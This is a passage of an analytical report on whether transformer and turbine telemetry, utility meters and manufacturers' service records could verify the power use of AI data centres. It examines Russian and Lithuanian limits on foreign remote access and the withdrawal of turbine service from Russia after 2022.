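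Pumps also change the load inferred from a temperature rise. Under the guide's values, a 30 °C rise implies 68% load if the pumps push the oil around the tank and 74% if they force it through the windings. An owner could make the load look smaller by running the fans harder than necessary. Siemens Energy's monitoring can log when fans and pumps run, and an investigator should ask for that log along with the temperatures.

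The formula also assumes that the load has been steady for hours, because tonnes of oil warm slowly. With fans on, the guide's values imply that the oil completes about 63% of its temperature change in 75 minutes. Suppose a data centre's training run raises the transformer's load from 50% to 100%. After 15 minutes, the oil has warmed from 22.8 °C to only 28.1 °C above the air temperature, and the formula gives a load of 61%. After three hours, it gives 96%.

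A series of readings can correct for most of this delay:

settled rise = current rise + 75 minutes × rate of warming

At the 15-minute mark, the oil is 28.1 °C above ambient and warming by about 0.32 °C a minute. With a time constant of 75 minutes, the rise would settle at 28.1 + 75 × 0.32 = 52 °C, which is the rise at full load. This estimate needs at least two readings, because a single reading doesn't give the rate of warming.

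Cooling is harder to model than warming. The guide reports a test in which engineers ran a 250 MVA transformer at 150% load and then cut it to 30%. Three and a half hours later the oil was at 46.8 °C, while the calculation had predicted 35.3 °C. Anyone who assumed the measured temperature had settled would have inferred a load of about 69% instead of 30%. The overload makes this an extreme case, but the oil could also stay warm for hours after AI servers stop. When checking a pause in AI work, it would be sensible to wait most of a day before accusing anybody of breaking it.

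Oil temperature cannot show the rapid power swings of a training run. It also slightly overstates the average load, because heat grows with the square of the current. A site that alternated every few seconds between 140 MW and 80 MW would average 110 MW but heat the oil as much as a steady 114 MW load.

### Shared load and shared substations

Even a perfect reading covers only one transformer. Data centres usually have spare transformer capacity so that a failure doesn't shut them down. Suppose a site draws 80 MW through two 100 MVA transformers that share the load equally. Each carries about 40 MW, so a manufacturer with data from only one might estimate the site at half its real size. If the owner switched off the other transformer for maintenance, the reading would double even if the computing hadn't changed. Sharing also keeps each transformer below half load, where oil temperature is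 least informative.

An investigator needs readings from every transformer that feeds the site, and the transformers may come from different manufacturers. Rolles and colleagues describe how a buyer can approve one standard design and order it from several manufacturers, partly because factory capacity is scarce.

If a utility's transformer feeds a data centre, a factory and a small town, its load is the total for all three. To isolate the data centre's load, the investigator would have to find a transformer closer to the servers that supplies only the data centre. The guide classes transformers of up to 2.5 MVA as distribution transformers, and a 130 MW site would need more than fifty of that size, plus spares. Their loads could show which halls were busy. But many transformers inside buildings are dry-type units, which have no oil, so neither the temperature formula nor dissolved-gas analysis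 applies to them. Hitachi Energy sells a version of its hub for dry-type transformers that measures the windings' temperature, and a more advanced version that also measures current and voltage.

A transformer without sensors gives its manufacturer very little evidence that a data centre is running. The manufacturer's records may end with delivery and assembly, and they would be the same if the data centre stood empty.

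### The utility's meter

The utility already knows how much power most grid-connected sites use, because it bills large customers by meter. The meter records the energy they use and usually the load at short intervals. These readings are more accurate than any estimate based on the temperature of a transformer's oil. The utility and the customer have opposite interests in the reading, as GE Vernova and Latvenergo do in running hours. Grid operators can also measure power further up the line. Siemens' *Electrification X Distribution Grid Monitoring* (2026) describes devices that record it on individual medium-voltage feeders.

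Transformer data would be most useful where the meter is too coarse or the utility can't be trusted. One meter may cover a campus of several buildings, and if each building has its own transformers, their readings can show which building's load has dropped. A utility might help a customer hide its consumption, particularly if the state owns the utility and wants the data centre kept secret. If the meter showed 40 MW while the transformers' current implied 80 MVA, the investigator would have good reason to inspect the site.

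Either source gives only the power drawn from the grid. A site with its own turbines could be using far more, and estimating the number of chips from the megawatts is as uncertain here as it is at Southaven.

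## State limits on foreign remote access: Russia and Lithuania

The owner of a turbine can cut the turbine's connection to the manufacturer, and a government can require every owner in the country to do so. The turbines will keep running without it. Russia and Lithuania have both restricted foreign companies' remote access to power equipment, for reasons unrelated to AI. Russia's rule mainly limits where the equipment's readings may be sent, while Lithuania's limits who may control the equipment.

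### Russia's plan to end foreign monitoring

In 2015 Russia's Energy Ministry planned to stop Siemens, Alstom and General Electric from monitoring gas turbines they had already sold in the country. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the ministry's reason was that strategically important information should be available only to Russian companies.

None of the three had a monitoring centre in Russia, so the readings went to each turbine's country of origin. Siemens and General Electric made about 70% of the turbines in Russia that were monitored from abroad, and a few other Western and Japanese manufacturers made the rest. The manufacturers' home countries had all imposed sanctions on Russia the year before. The arrangement let companies in those countries see when Russian power stations were running, which is probably why the ministry disliked it.

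The ministry may also have had a commercial motive. The working group behind the plan was responsible for replacing imported gas turbine technology with Russian products. Alexander Smirnov, editor of a turbine trade magazine, said service contracts earned manufacturers more than the turbines themselves. Russian service firms would have a better chance of winning those contracts if foreign manufacturers lost access to turbine readings.

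Foreign remote access often came with the turbine. Sergey Pikin, director of Russia's Energy Development Fund, told Realnoe Vremya's *At cyber crossroads* that most software in the Russian energy sector was foreign. A company that bought a Siemens turbine found it easiest to buy the control system from Siemens too.

UNIAN reports that manufacturers normally secure, from the start, the right to receive data. However, this contractual right gives them little protection against a new law.

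### Order No. 1015

Russia eventually adopted a rule that was less blunt than the plan. The Ministry of Energy's Order No. 1015, *Об утверждении требований в отношении базовых (обязательных) функций и информационной безопасности объектов*, sets security requirements for the remote monitoring of power equipment. The energy minister signed it on 6 November 2018, and it took effect in August 2019, six months after publication. It names no foreign company and doesn't explicitly ban foreign monitoring.

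The order covers remote monitoring of gas turbines over 25 MW and of transformers rated above 63 MVA that operate at 110 kV or more. It also covers steam and hydro turbines of at least 5 MW, and the boilers that supply those steam turbines.

These limits apply to each machine, not to the whole plant. The same rule would exempt the 14 Titan 130s at Southaven, because each produces only about 13 MW. A developer could build a gigawatt plant from such turbines, and the order would not cover any of them. A 100 MVA transformer at a data centre's substation would be large enough to qualify, but the small ones near the server halls would not.

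Paragraph 23 requires monitoring data to be collected, stored and transmitted through data centres in Russia. A system like GE Vernova's, which sends readings from the plant to a central database abroad, would presumably break this requirement. Data sent over a public network must also be protected by security tools that have passed a Russian conformity check.

The order allows remote control only after the control software has passed a check for hidden functions. It defines remote control as the ability to change how the equipment runs or switch it off from a distance.

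Each plant operator must also draw up a list of threats to its monitoring system. The sources it must consider include criminals, competitors, dishonest partners, and the makers of the equipment and software. The ministry's list of harms includes unauthorised copying of data, physical damage and loss of control, so the order covers spying by a manufacturer as well as sabotage.

A new monitoring system may not start operating until it has a certificate of compliance. The order's duties fall on the plant operator and apply only where a monitoring system is in use. Because the order doesn't require a plant to have one, an operator who can't get a certificate can avoid the duties by turning the monitoring off.

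### What could still leave Russia

*Analytic note. Review of the order of the Ministry of Energy*, by Polezhaev and Zavedenskaya, two analysts at a Russian security firm, gives the software on GE's on-site monitor as an example of the systems the order covers. It also points out that paragraph 23 lists the collection, storage and transmission of data but not their processing, so on a literal reading a manufacturer could still analyse Russian data abroad.

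The certification rules close most of that gap. The ministry confirmed that both the server at the plant and the service company's processing server need certificates. According to Polezhaev and Zavedenskaya, a server outside Russia can't get one. Russian controls on the import and export of encryption tools are another obstacle. In reply to the firm, the ministry also said that the order applied to systems that can only monitor and not control, so a one-way connection, which would prevent sabotage, did not exempt a plant.

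It is unclear how manufacturers complied between August 2019 and 2022, when many of them withdrew service from Russia. The order doesn't require the monitoring company to be Russian-owned, so a manufacturer could have run a certified centre in Russia through a subsidiary. It could also have left the work to a Russian firm, or its customers could have disconnected from its monitoring.

These options would have affected a verifier differently. A manufacturer with a Russian subsidiary might still have known the load of each turbine, but the records would have been on servers in Russia, where the government could seize them or forbid their release. If a Russian firm had taken over, the manufacturer might have known only what customers chose to tell it.

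Russian engineers have since developed a replacement for foreign monitoring systems. Orlov, Krylova and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent system for monitoring and diagnostics of gas turbine installation elements (ISMDEGTU)*, describe a system from a Moscow university that takes more than 3,500 signals from each turbine, 600 of them in real time, and stores the data in Russia. A plant with a system like this has detailed evidence of its load. The Russian government could probably get that evidence, but a foreign verifier would need the government's help and would have to trust the data it provided.

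### Lithuania's law of 2024

Lithuania's parliament passed its restrictions on 12 November 2024 by 79 votes to one, with six abstentions, according to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024). The law covers solar plants, wind farms and batteries with a capacity above 100 kW, a threshold that more than 1,000 Lithuanian solar and wind farms exceeded. Russia's threshold for gas turbines is 250 times higher.

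The restrictions apply to companies from any country that Lithuania's National Security Strategy lists as a threat, including China. pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar wind storage devices* (2024) gives a start date of 1 May 2025 for new projects and a deadline of 1 May 2026 for existing ones. Owners may keep their Chinese equipment and buy more. Lithuania considered a complete ban but dropped the idea, according to pv Europe's *Lithuania rising cyber attacks test resilience energy networks*, which notes that low cost had made Chinese technology popular.

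Lithuania's law seems to target control more than observation. According to ESMC's *Lithuanian parliament bans remote access of companies from China to Lithuanian solar*, which paraphrases the law's central article, companies from the listed countries must not have access that lets them change a plant's output or switch it on or off. (ESMC is a lobby group for European solar manufacturers, which compete with Chinese ones.) A Chinese manufacturer that received readings through a data diode would have no such access, so on this wording it could probably keep receiving them.

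Owners may go further than the law requires. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* says that manufacturers are no longer allowed to carry out updates, maintenance or configuration changes remotely without a third party. An owner who has to hire a local firm for that work anyway might find it simpler to disconnect the manufacturer than to prove that a connection carries data only one way.

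The law doesn't cover gas turbines or transformers. It could affect an AI data centre that uses batteries to smooth its load, because any battery big enough for that would be far above 100 kW. The restrictions depend on the supplier's nationality, so they would apply to a Chinese battery but not to a Tesla Megapack.

The Lithuanian government's *Aiškinamasis raštas*, an explanatory note to a package of energy bills from 2026, describes a gap in enforcement. If an official of the energy regulator finds that a plant with a permit breaks the rule, the official issues a binding instruction to its operator. But some plants above 100 kW don't need a permit, and the existing procedure doesn't cover them.

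One of the bills, the Lithuanian government's *Lietuvos Respublikos elektros energetikos įstatymo Nr. VIII-1881* (2026), would extend the procedure to those plants and require the grid operator to report violations to the regulator. The planned start date was 1 July 2026, two months after the deadline for existing plants, so the government was still deciding who would check compliance after that deadline had passed.

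Lithuania wants to know that no forbidden connection exists, which is hard to establish if the equipment might contain a radio that its owner doesn't know about. Lithuania's task is in some ways the reverse of a verifier's, which is to check that a connection carries genuine readings.

### Undocumented devices in Chinese inverters

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and an inverter converts it into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most large inverters connect to the internet so the manufacturer can monitor and update them. An owner can put a firewall on that connection, but a separate cellular radio inside the inverter would bypass the firewall.

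In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of the two said that such devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters didn't name the manufacturers or say how many inverters the experts had examined.

This is weak evidence of a plan to sabotage the grid, because a manufacturer might have used the same circuit board in several products and left an unneeded radio on it. An undocumented radio is a security problem whatever its purpose. To judge whether the radios were meant for sabotage, outside experts would need to know which models were involved and what the radios could do.

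The report added to the pressure on other governments, but it can't have prompted Lithuania's law, which passed six months earlier. PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes ‘mainstream’*, a December 2025 interview, discusses the effect of the reports and says the Czech Republic had followed Lithuania's lead.

In May 2026 a European Commission official went further, saying publicly that the Commission had evidence that an attacker could disturb Europe's power supply through inverters from countries it considers high-risk (Pandiello, *EU ban on Chinese inverters driven by cybersecurity, dependency risks*, 2026). This claim doesn't confirm the hidden radios or show that anybody has tried to cause a blackout.

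Experts disagree more about how large a disruption could be than about whether one is possible. DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026) reports that they think a Europe-wide blackout through Chinese inverters is unlikely, but that an attacker could perhaps disrupt supply in particular regions. China supplies 61% of Europe's imported inverters.

The EU has so far moved to block EU funding for some Chinese solar technology while leaving existing systems in place, according to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters*, by the law firm CMS, includes access to operational data among the Commission's concerns. This concern matters more to a verifier than the fear of sabotage, because a verifier would want that data.

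### The case for keeping the connection

Manufacturers and plant owners reply that remote access prevents failures. The American solar industry association, SEIA (2026), points out that companies use it to monitor devices, automate maintenance and fix security flaws in the software. It argues that good controls can keep the risk of cyberattacks low. Governments that restrict remote access face a trade-off, since an inverter that its manufacturer can't update may keep a known flaw for longer.

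Russian engineers agree that monitoring is valuable. Orlov and colleagues say it reduces the risk of unplanned shutdowns and helps operators plan repairs. To solve the security problem, they propose keeping the monitoring but replacing the foreign company with a domestic one. This works only if the domestic firm understands the turbine well enough. A manufacturer can compare a strange vibration with readings from hundreds of similar turbines, while a Russian firm may have data from only a few.

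Lithuania's business confederation, LVK (2024), objected to the draft law on other grounds. It argued that the plants' operators would be the first to suffer from an intrusion and had therefore already installed protections. New EU-wide cybersecurity rules would also apply to many of them.

This is a good argument about the risk to a single plant, but it is less convincing about the grid. An owner has reason to protect its own revenue, but would bear only part of the losses if an attacker switched off hundreds of plants at once. A thousand plants of just over 100 kW total more than 100 MW, and many Lithuanian plants are much larger than that minimum. The government therefore has a reason to want more protection than each owner would choose to buy.

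The International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) describes the problem as balancing security against the price and pace of new energy projects. Restricting access is cheaper than replacing the equipment, which probably explains why Lithuania settled for restrictions.

### If a host state closes the connection to AI data centres

A data diode addresses fears of sabotage but not of espionage. At an AI data centre, the load itself may be secret because it reveals information about the computing. A suspicious government would most want to protect the very reading a verifier needs, so the verifier would need that government's consent, perhaps through a treaty.

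Russia's ministry wanted to keep the readings of ordinary power stations from foreign companies. A government that saw AI as central to its military strength would have a stronger motive to do the same for its data centres, and the governments a verifier would most want to watch are likely to see AI that way. They could also cite Lithuania, a democracy, as a precedent. They could model a law on Lithuania's, extend it to gas turbines and all telemetry, and justify it on grounds of grid security without mentioning AI.

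Such a law would also make missing data harder to interpret. A verifier would have reason to investigate if the turbines at one data centre disappeared from the manufacturer's system while the rest of the country stayed connected. But if every turbine in the country disappeared on the day a new law took effect, the verifier could infer almost nothing about any particular site from the gap.

The verifier might get some warning before the connection closes. Russia's order took effect nine months after the minister signed it, and Lithuania gave existing plants almost eighteen months to comply. In that time a manufacturer could save each turbine's past readings, unless the law or its contract required it to delete them. Those readings would give inspectors a trusted heat rate and a normal load to compare with any later data, though they would not show what happened after the connection closed.

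The manufacturer might also keep its other service contacts with the turbines' owner. Order No. 1015 regulates remote monitoring systems and does not forbid an owner to report running hours for an invoice, order new blades or let engineers in for an outage. A verifier with access to those records could still establish that the turbines ran. But factored hours are poor evidence of load, so the verifier would no longer know how much power the data centre was using.

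## The withdrawal of turbine service from Russia after 2022

Russia's government had tried for years to limit what foreign manufacturers could learn from the country's turbines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the manufacturers withdrew, at first partly by choice and later because Western sanctions left them little alternative.

The suppliers' withdrawal from Russia tested whether they could put pressure on turbine owners by withholding parts and engineers. Suppliers also learn through service work whether a turbine is running and how hard, so a supplier that withdraws service to punish an owner can expect to lose that information.

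### Siemens Energy sells, General Electric stays

Siemens Energy said in March 2022 that it would stop all new business in Russia. By August it was preparing to sell or wind down its existing business there, at a cost of €200 million, according to *Siemens Energy blames Russia restructuring for wider 2022 loss* (Steitz and Käckenhoff, 2022). Interfax reported in *Siemens Energy starts restructuring business in Russia* that the company had told investors EU sanctions made its Russian operations unviable after 10 July.

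Siemens Energy sold two of its Russian businesses to Inter RAO, a Russian power company, that October. They were a transformer factory in Voronezh and a 65% stake in STGT, a gas turbine venture with the Russian manufacturer Power Machines, which kept the remaining 35%. Interfax's *Siemens Energy continues winding down Russian assets* cites an industry source who put the price of both at about €25 million.

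STGT had serviced 31 large turbines in 2021. Inter RAO, a Russian group that also runs power stations, therefore acquired a working service firm with trained staff and customers, and presumably much of the turbines' maintenance history. Siemens Energy lost access to information about those turbines, but the records probably survived within Inter RAO. A foreign verifier would find them about as hard to obtain as the records of an AI developer that owns, runs and repairs its own turbines.

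The sale of the transformer factory mattered less, because transformers need so little service that Siemens Energy had little to withhold from their owners.

General Electric took longer to leave. In March 2022 it suspended its Russian operations, except for essential medical equipment and support for existing power services. It kept servicing turbines at Russian power stations for another fifteen months, during which its customers there could still use its monitoring system.

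Some of GE's commitments had many years left. GE (2015) announced a 16-year service agreement for Kazanskaya CHP-2, a new plant in Kazan, and described its local engineering facilities as crucial to winning the contract. The agreement would have run until about 2031. A verifier relying on it for a long record of the plant's use would have lost that source after about half that time.

### The stop in June 2023

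The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, ended the arrangement by banning American companies and people from supplying engineering services to anyone in Russia, directly or indirectly, without a licence or other legal exception (*Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determinations*, 2023). OFAC issued the ban on 19 May 2023, and it took effect on 18 June.

GE stopped servicing gas turbines in Russia on 19 June and blocked access from Russia to its monitoring system, according to RBC Ukraine's *General Electric stops servicing gas turbines in Russia*, which cited the Russian business daily Kommersant. TASS's *General Electric discontinues servicing equipment in Russia effective June 19* adds that GE gave no explanation for cutting off the monitoring and did not comment to Kommersant.

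GE's gas turbines in Russia had a capacity of about 5 GW, and the generating units that contained them had about 8 GW. Most of the difference is probably steam turbines that run on the gas turbines' exhaust heat. The steam turbines lose their steam when the gas turbines stop, so 8 GW is the better measure of the capacity the Russian grid could have lost.

Only one turbine, the 405 MW 9HA.01 at Kazan CHP-3, was from GE's most advanced class. Several others were from the older F class. The power company Unipro had 9FAs at Surgut and Shatura, and EL5-Energo's Sredneuralskaya plant had a 9FB, the same model as the two turbines at Riga.

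Closing access "from Russia" most naturally means that Russian customers could no longer log in, so GE could in principle have kept receiving the turbines' readings for a while. But owners who got no warnings or advice in return had little reason to keep sending readings to an American company. GE probably stopped receiving them that summer, if not on the day access closed.

The American ban didn't clearly require that. It prohibits supplying engineering services to people in Russia. Receiving a turbine's readings isn't obviously a service to its owner, but diagnosing a fault and phoning the plant would be. A cautious company would probably not test the distinction, although OFAC could have issued a licence to settle it.

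The episode also shows that some Russian plants were still using GE's monitoring in 2023, despite Russia's rules on where such data could go.

Leaving Russia cost GE fairly little. GE's *Form 10-Q* (2023) records a charge of $0.2 billion over the first nine months of 2023, mostly in its Power segment, after the United States expanded its sanctions. The charge was less than 2% of that segment's revenue of $11.9 billion in the same period. GE also reported that the sanctions reduced its backlog of gas turbine services, but the segment's total services backlog still grew.

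### Fast and slow effects

On 19 June a Russian operator lost access to GE's early warnings and to the advice GE gave after a turbine tripped. The turbine's condition had not changed since the day before, and it would not need new hot-section parts until its next major inspection.

At the usual interval between hot-section inspections, a turbine that runs steadily for 8,000 hours a year needs one after:

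24,000 hours ÷ 8,000 hours a year = 3 years

After overhauling a turbine in the Russian city of Ufa, GE (2020) similarly equated 5,000 running hours with about seven months. At that rate, 24,000 hours would take a little under three years.

Turbines were at different points in this cycle when GE left. If their inspection dates were spread evenly, a steadily running turbine had a year and a half left on average. Stocks of parts would add to that:

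| Effect on the owner | Time after the supplier leaves |
|---|---|
| No remote warnings or advice | Same day |
| Combustor inspection due (every 8,000 hours) | Up to 1 year |
| Hot-section inspection due (every 24,000 hours) | Up to 3 years |
| Hot-section parts run out, if the owner has one spare set | 3 to 6 years |

An owner can delay the need for parts by running the turbine less. At 4,000 hours a year, the 24,000-hour interval lasts six years instead of three. (This works only if the owner doesn't start the turbine so often that it reaches its limit on starts first.)

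Withdrawing service is therefore a poor way to stop a particular AI training run, which may last only a few months. A data centre whose turbines had just been inspected could finish several such runs before it needed new blades. Suddenly losing advice might cause an earlier shutdown, but only if something else went wrong.

### Stocks, imports and home-made parts

Russian turbine owners had time to prepare. T Plus, a large generating company, told Kommersant in June 2023 that it had expected Western suppliers to leave and had enough parts for the moment, TASS reported. Inter RAO pointed to its joint venture with GE, which was working on making GE turbine parts in Russia.

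The government had also allowed parallel imports of GE gas turbines under Russian law, through an order that took effect on 6 May 2022, more than a year before GE stopped service (Interfax, *Russia allows parallel imports of GE gas turbines*, 2022). Parallel imports are goods that a trader brings in without the rights holder's permission, usually after buying them in a third country. The trader still had to find somebody abroad who was willing to sell.

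This route may have helped for a while. Kommersant noted in June 2023 that neither the EU nor the US had yet directly sanctioned gas turbine parts for Russia. But in October 2026 Anton Alikhanov, Russia's industry minister, told the state broadcaster Vesti that Russia could no longer import these turbines or their spare parts. He was explaining the need for domestic production and had some reason to exaggerate, but he probably would not have said this if parallel imports were working well.

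Parallel imports also weaken parts orders as evidence. If a trader in another country buys a set of blades and ships it to Russia, the manufacturer records the sale in the trader's country. An investigator who sees no orders from the Russian turbine's owner for years could wrongly conclude that the turbine was idle.

Unipro gives the most detailed account of how an owner managed without GE. According to Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023*, which summarises the company's draft annual report, Unipro set up its own repair centre. At the end of 2023 the centre's engineers assessed the gas turbines at Surgut without GE for the first time, and decided that the turbines could run until their next full inspection.

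Unipro had Russian factories copy parts it used to import, and looked for contractors to refurbish the spares in its warehouse. It planned a full inspection of one unit at Shatura in 2024 and of two at Surgut in 2025. These dates fit the three-year estimate well. The annual report describes only preparations, so it can't show whether the copied parts lasted.

Unipro's German parent, Uniper, owns almost 84% of the company but said it had effectively had no operational control since the end of 2022. A Russian state agency has managed Uniper's shares since April 2023. An investigator would therefore have been no more able to get the turbines' records from Uniper's head office in Germany than from GE.

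Other owners tried to make the old parts last longer. Radin, Lenev and colleagues (2024), in *Расчетно-экспериментальное обоснование увеличения межремонтного интервала охлаждаемых лопаток газовых турбин SGT5-2000E*, made an engineering case for running a Siemens model past the manufacturer's replacement date for its hot parts. Most of them worked for Mosenergo, which runs such turbines. Owners also make this argument in peacetime, as Williams did for an American plant. Each 10% added to a 24,000-hour interval gives a turbine running continuously another 100 days.

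### The scheme to spare foreign turbines

From 2022, Russian generating companies that had trouble servicing a foreign turbine could also ask the grid operator to start it last, and only if a district was short of power. In return, the company gave up as much as 10% of its capacity payment, the money a plant earns for being available.

The scheme lapsed on 1 January 2025. Interfax's *Mechanism to preserve resources of foreign power turbines not extended* (2025) quotes Fyodor Opadchy, head of the grid operator, as saying that generating companies had shown no great demand for an extension. Opadchy took this as a sign that the situation was neither critical nor getting worse.

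Low demand is decent evidence that few owners were desperate, because a company that feared losing a turbine it couldn't easily replace would probably accept a 10% cut. But owners could also have kept their turbines running because they needed the revenue, and put off dealing with worn blades.

The statement also came rather early, 19 months after GE left, when a steadily running turbine had logged about 12,500 hours. If inspection dates were spread evenly, only about half of such turbines would have reached a hot-section inspection in that time, and some of their owners still had original parts in stock.

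The scheme would have made it hard to judge a plant from its running hours. A turbine might have been idle because it was broken, because nobody needed its power, or because its owner was limiting wear on the blades. By then the grid operator could distinguish these cases better than GE could, because owners had to report every month whether a turbine needed to be used sparingly.

### Results by the end of 2026

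A turbine running steadily since GE's departure would have logged nearly 28,000 hours by December 2026. By then, almost every such turbine should either have had a hot-section inspection without GE or be overdue for one. Most of the published evidence on how these inspections went comes from the firms that did them.

STGT, the former Siemens venture, has grown slightly under its Russian owners. According to www1.ru's *Russia has mastered its F-class turbine blades* (2026), it now services 34 turbines in Russia and Belarus, and in 2025 it carried out nine major gas turbine inspections and restored about 4,500 turbine components. Two power stations installed F-class blades that a manufacturer made to STGT's own documentation, and STGT said interim inspections found them reliable.

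STGT is a favourable case because its staff had worked on Siemens turbines for years with Siemens's help. Its results are weaker evidence about GE's turbines, whose owners had to replace GE, which had not sold them its service business.

A service centre of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, did almost 100 jobs on GE and Siemens turbines in 2025, ranging from inspections with a small camera to major repairs, according to www1.ru's *General Electric and Siemens gas turbine repair mastered at Rosatom* (2026). The centre's director said that unscheduled repairs had become less common. This would be the most useful result if it came with numbers, but the report gives neither a failure rate nor a figure for earlier years.

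Russian firms have made the most progress with smaller turbines. Interfax's *Gazprom localizes 32 MW turbine "in metal," testing underway on pipeline* (2025) describes a turbine that the Nevsky Plant in St Petersburg makes under a foreign licence. By 2024 the plant could make all of the turbine's hot-section parts in Russia, and in 2025 it was testing them on Gazprom's pipelines. This model drives gas compressors, but Gazprom has looked into using it to generate electricity. At 32 MW, it is similar in size to many turbines that AI developers now buy.

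The evidence by class looks like this:

| Class | Example | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| H | One GE 9HA.01 in Kazan | No overhaul in these repair firms' announcements |
| F | GE 9FA, Siemens SGT5-4000F | Russian-made blades in use at two power stations; Unipro prepared its own 9FA inspections |
| E | Siemens SGT5-2000E | Engineering case for longer intervals |
| Small | 32 MW compressor turbine | All hot-section parts made in Russia, endurance tests in 2025 |

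The Kazan turbine would be the hardest test. Yurii Melnykov, an independent analyst, said in 2023 that its class was beyond the abilities of Russian manufacturers, RBC Ukraine reported. He also thought neighbouring regions could supply Kazan with power if the turbine stopped. On a large grid, disabling one turbine may therefore put little pressure on anyone but its owner. A data centre without a grid connection would be more vulnerable, unless it had spare turbines.

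Russian officials say that the problem is nearly solved. Alikhanov told Vesti that Russian firms could by then repair almost all foreign turbines, after using reverse engineering and chemical analysis to work out what the parts are made of. In December 2026 Andrei Maksimov of the Russian Ministry of Energy rejected a proposal for a special programme to replace foreign turbines with Russian ones, because Russian manufacturers were ready to repair the existing machines.

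The proposal had come from Pavel Snikkars, chief executive of T Plus, which uses Siemens, GE and Alstom turbines. Snikkars argued that the country had to decide on replacement before 2030 and that replacement was unaffordable at current prices without support. T Plus had a reason to overstate the difficulty because it wanted help with the cost. The ministry would have to find the money or add it to customers' bills, which gave it an incentive to play the difficulty down.

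Sergei Rozhenko, an analyst at the consultancy Kept, thought both sides were partly right. In his view, repairing the foreign turbines and extending their lives loses money, but replacing them would cost so much that it probably wouldn't pay either.

New Russian turbines are not a quick alternative. In October 2026 Power Machines' 300 MW gas turbine was still at the sketch-design stage, and the company was discussing it with possible customers, according to PRIME's *"Силовые машины" обсуждают новую газовую турбину на 300 МВт* (2026). The following month the energy ministry said the company had been late in delivering 30 of 36 turbines, according to Kommersant's *Минэнерго сообщило о задержке поставок 30 турбин «Силовыми машинами»* (2026). Steam turbine delays of up to two years had led to the cancellation of 2 GW of modernisation projects.

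The withdrawal of service therefore seems to have made Russian gas power more expensive and held back its renewal without shutting down much of it. That was partly luck, because an older fleet would have needed major parts sooner. The ministry had put Russia's gas turbine units at 22 GW and said that 13 GW of them had used less than half of their standard service life.

### The Nord Stream turbine

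Siemens Energy also maintained the turbines that pushed Russian gas into the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to Germany. In 2022 one of them was in Canada for an overhaul when Canadian sanctions blocked its return. Canada granted an exemption in July, and the turbine reached Germany but went no further.

By August, Berlin and Moscow were arguing over the documents needed to move the turbine, according to Steitz and Käckenhoff. The pipeline was running at 20% of capacity, which Moscow blamed on faulty or delayed equipment. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said the company was willing to keep maintaining the turbines if Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, wanted it to.

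Western governments could delay a turbine that Russia said it needed, and Russia could leave the turbine in Germany and cite its absence as a reason to deliver less gas. Withholding service puts pressure on an owner only if the owner wants the machine to run. Otherwise, it gives the owner an excuse not to run it.

An AI developer could use a similar excuse. If its turbines stopped sending telemetry after a dispute with the manufacturer, the developer could blame the dispute even if it had disconnected the cable itself. A verifier would need to find out from the manufacturer exactly when the data stopped and what the manufacturer had done to the connection that day.

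Siemens Energy knew a great deal about the turbine in Germany. Everybody knew where it was and that it was not running, but the company's engineers had just overhauled it and could judge better than most whether its condition justified leaving it there. However, they had this knowledge of only one turbine, and it would have gone out of date soon after the turbine returned to Russia.

### Baker Hughes and Arctic LNG 2

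Because of sanctions, the Western company Baker Hughes refused to supply equipment for Arctic LNG 2, a gas liquefaction project in northern Russia, and the Chinese company Harbin Guanghan Gas Turbine supplied some instead, as Anna Fedyunina of Moscow's Higher School of Economics wrote in the magazine Biznes Dnevnik (2025).

Baker Hughes services machines in Nigeria but has no similar tie to a Chinese turbine in the Arctic. If Harbin Guanghan services or monitors its turbines there, the evidence of their use is in China, where an American court order would be of little help.

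GE could no longer monitor turbines that had already been running for years. If a supplier refuses a sale, it may never be able to monitor the turbine the customer buys instead, which can last for decades. Sanctions of this kind could especially hinder a verifier if AI developers in the sanctioned country turned to a manufacturer whose government didn't want to cooperate.

### Leverage against visibility

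The supplier stops receiving data from the turbines almost at once, while the pressure on the owner builds over about three years. The sanctioning government therefore lacks the data that would show whether the sanctions are working for most of that period. In Russia's case, it had to rely on statements by officials and repair firms, or on evidence from outside the turbines, such as satellite images.

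Suppose an AI data centre has twelve turbines of 40 MW each, all running steadily, with inspection dates spread evenly over three years. The manufacturer leaves, and the owner has no spare parts and stops each turbine when its inspection falls due. The available capacity would fall as follows:

- On the day the manufacturer leaves: 12 × 40 = 480 MW
- After one year: 8 × 40 = 320 MW
- After eighteen months: 6 × 40 = 240 MW
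- After three years: 0 MW

The Russian experience suggests that few owners would shut down their turbines when service fell due. They could keep running them, take parts from one to repair another or buy copies. After eighteen months the true capacity might be anywhere from 240 MW to the full 480 MW, and the manufacturer would have no readings to narrow the range.

A government could try to keep track of whether turbines are running by banning parts but licensing remote monitoring. The owner might well agree, because an early warning is worth more when a damaged blade is hard to replace. But this would weaken the sanctions, because the manufacturer's advice would help the owner avoid failures and make its remaining parts last longer.

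The ban would also have little effect unless it reached every source of parts, while monitoring would need only one willing manufacturer. For finding out whether a data centre is running, keeping the monitoring connection is probably more useful than the extra pressure from cutting it. Withdrawing service is too slow to shut a data centre down within months.

A manufacturer that threatens to withdraw service, rather than withdrawing it, keeps receiving data and gives the owner a reason to cooperate. But a threat also gives the owner time to stock parts and train its own engineers. GE's fifteen extra months in Russia let it keep observing its turbines for about 10,000 hours of steady running, but also gave companies like T Plus that time to prepare. A developer that took such a threat seriously might be nearly independent of the manufacturer by the time anyone carried it out.

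According to the report on the ministry's decision, Russian energy expert Kirill Rodionov said that demand for Russian turbines could disappear if relations with the US and Europe returned to normal. Western manufacturers might then get their old customers back, but they would not automatically recover the missing years of data. Their engineers could ask for a plant's own logs and compare them with the wear on the hot parts. If the owner had replaced those parts with Russian copies, the wear would show only how long the copies had been in use.

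## Using supplier data as evidence in an AI agreement

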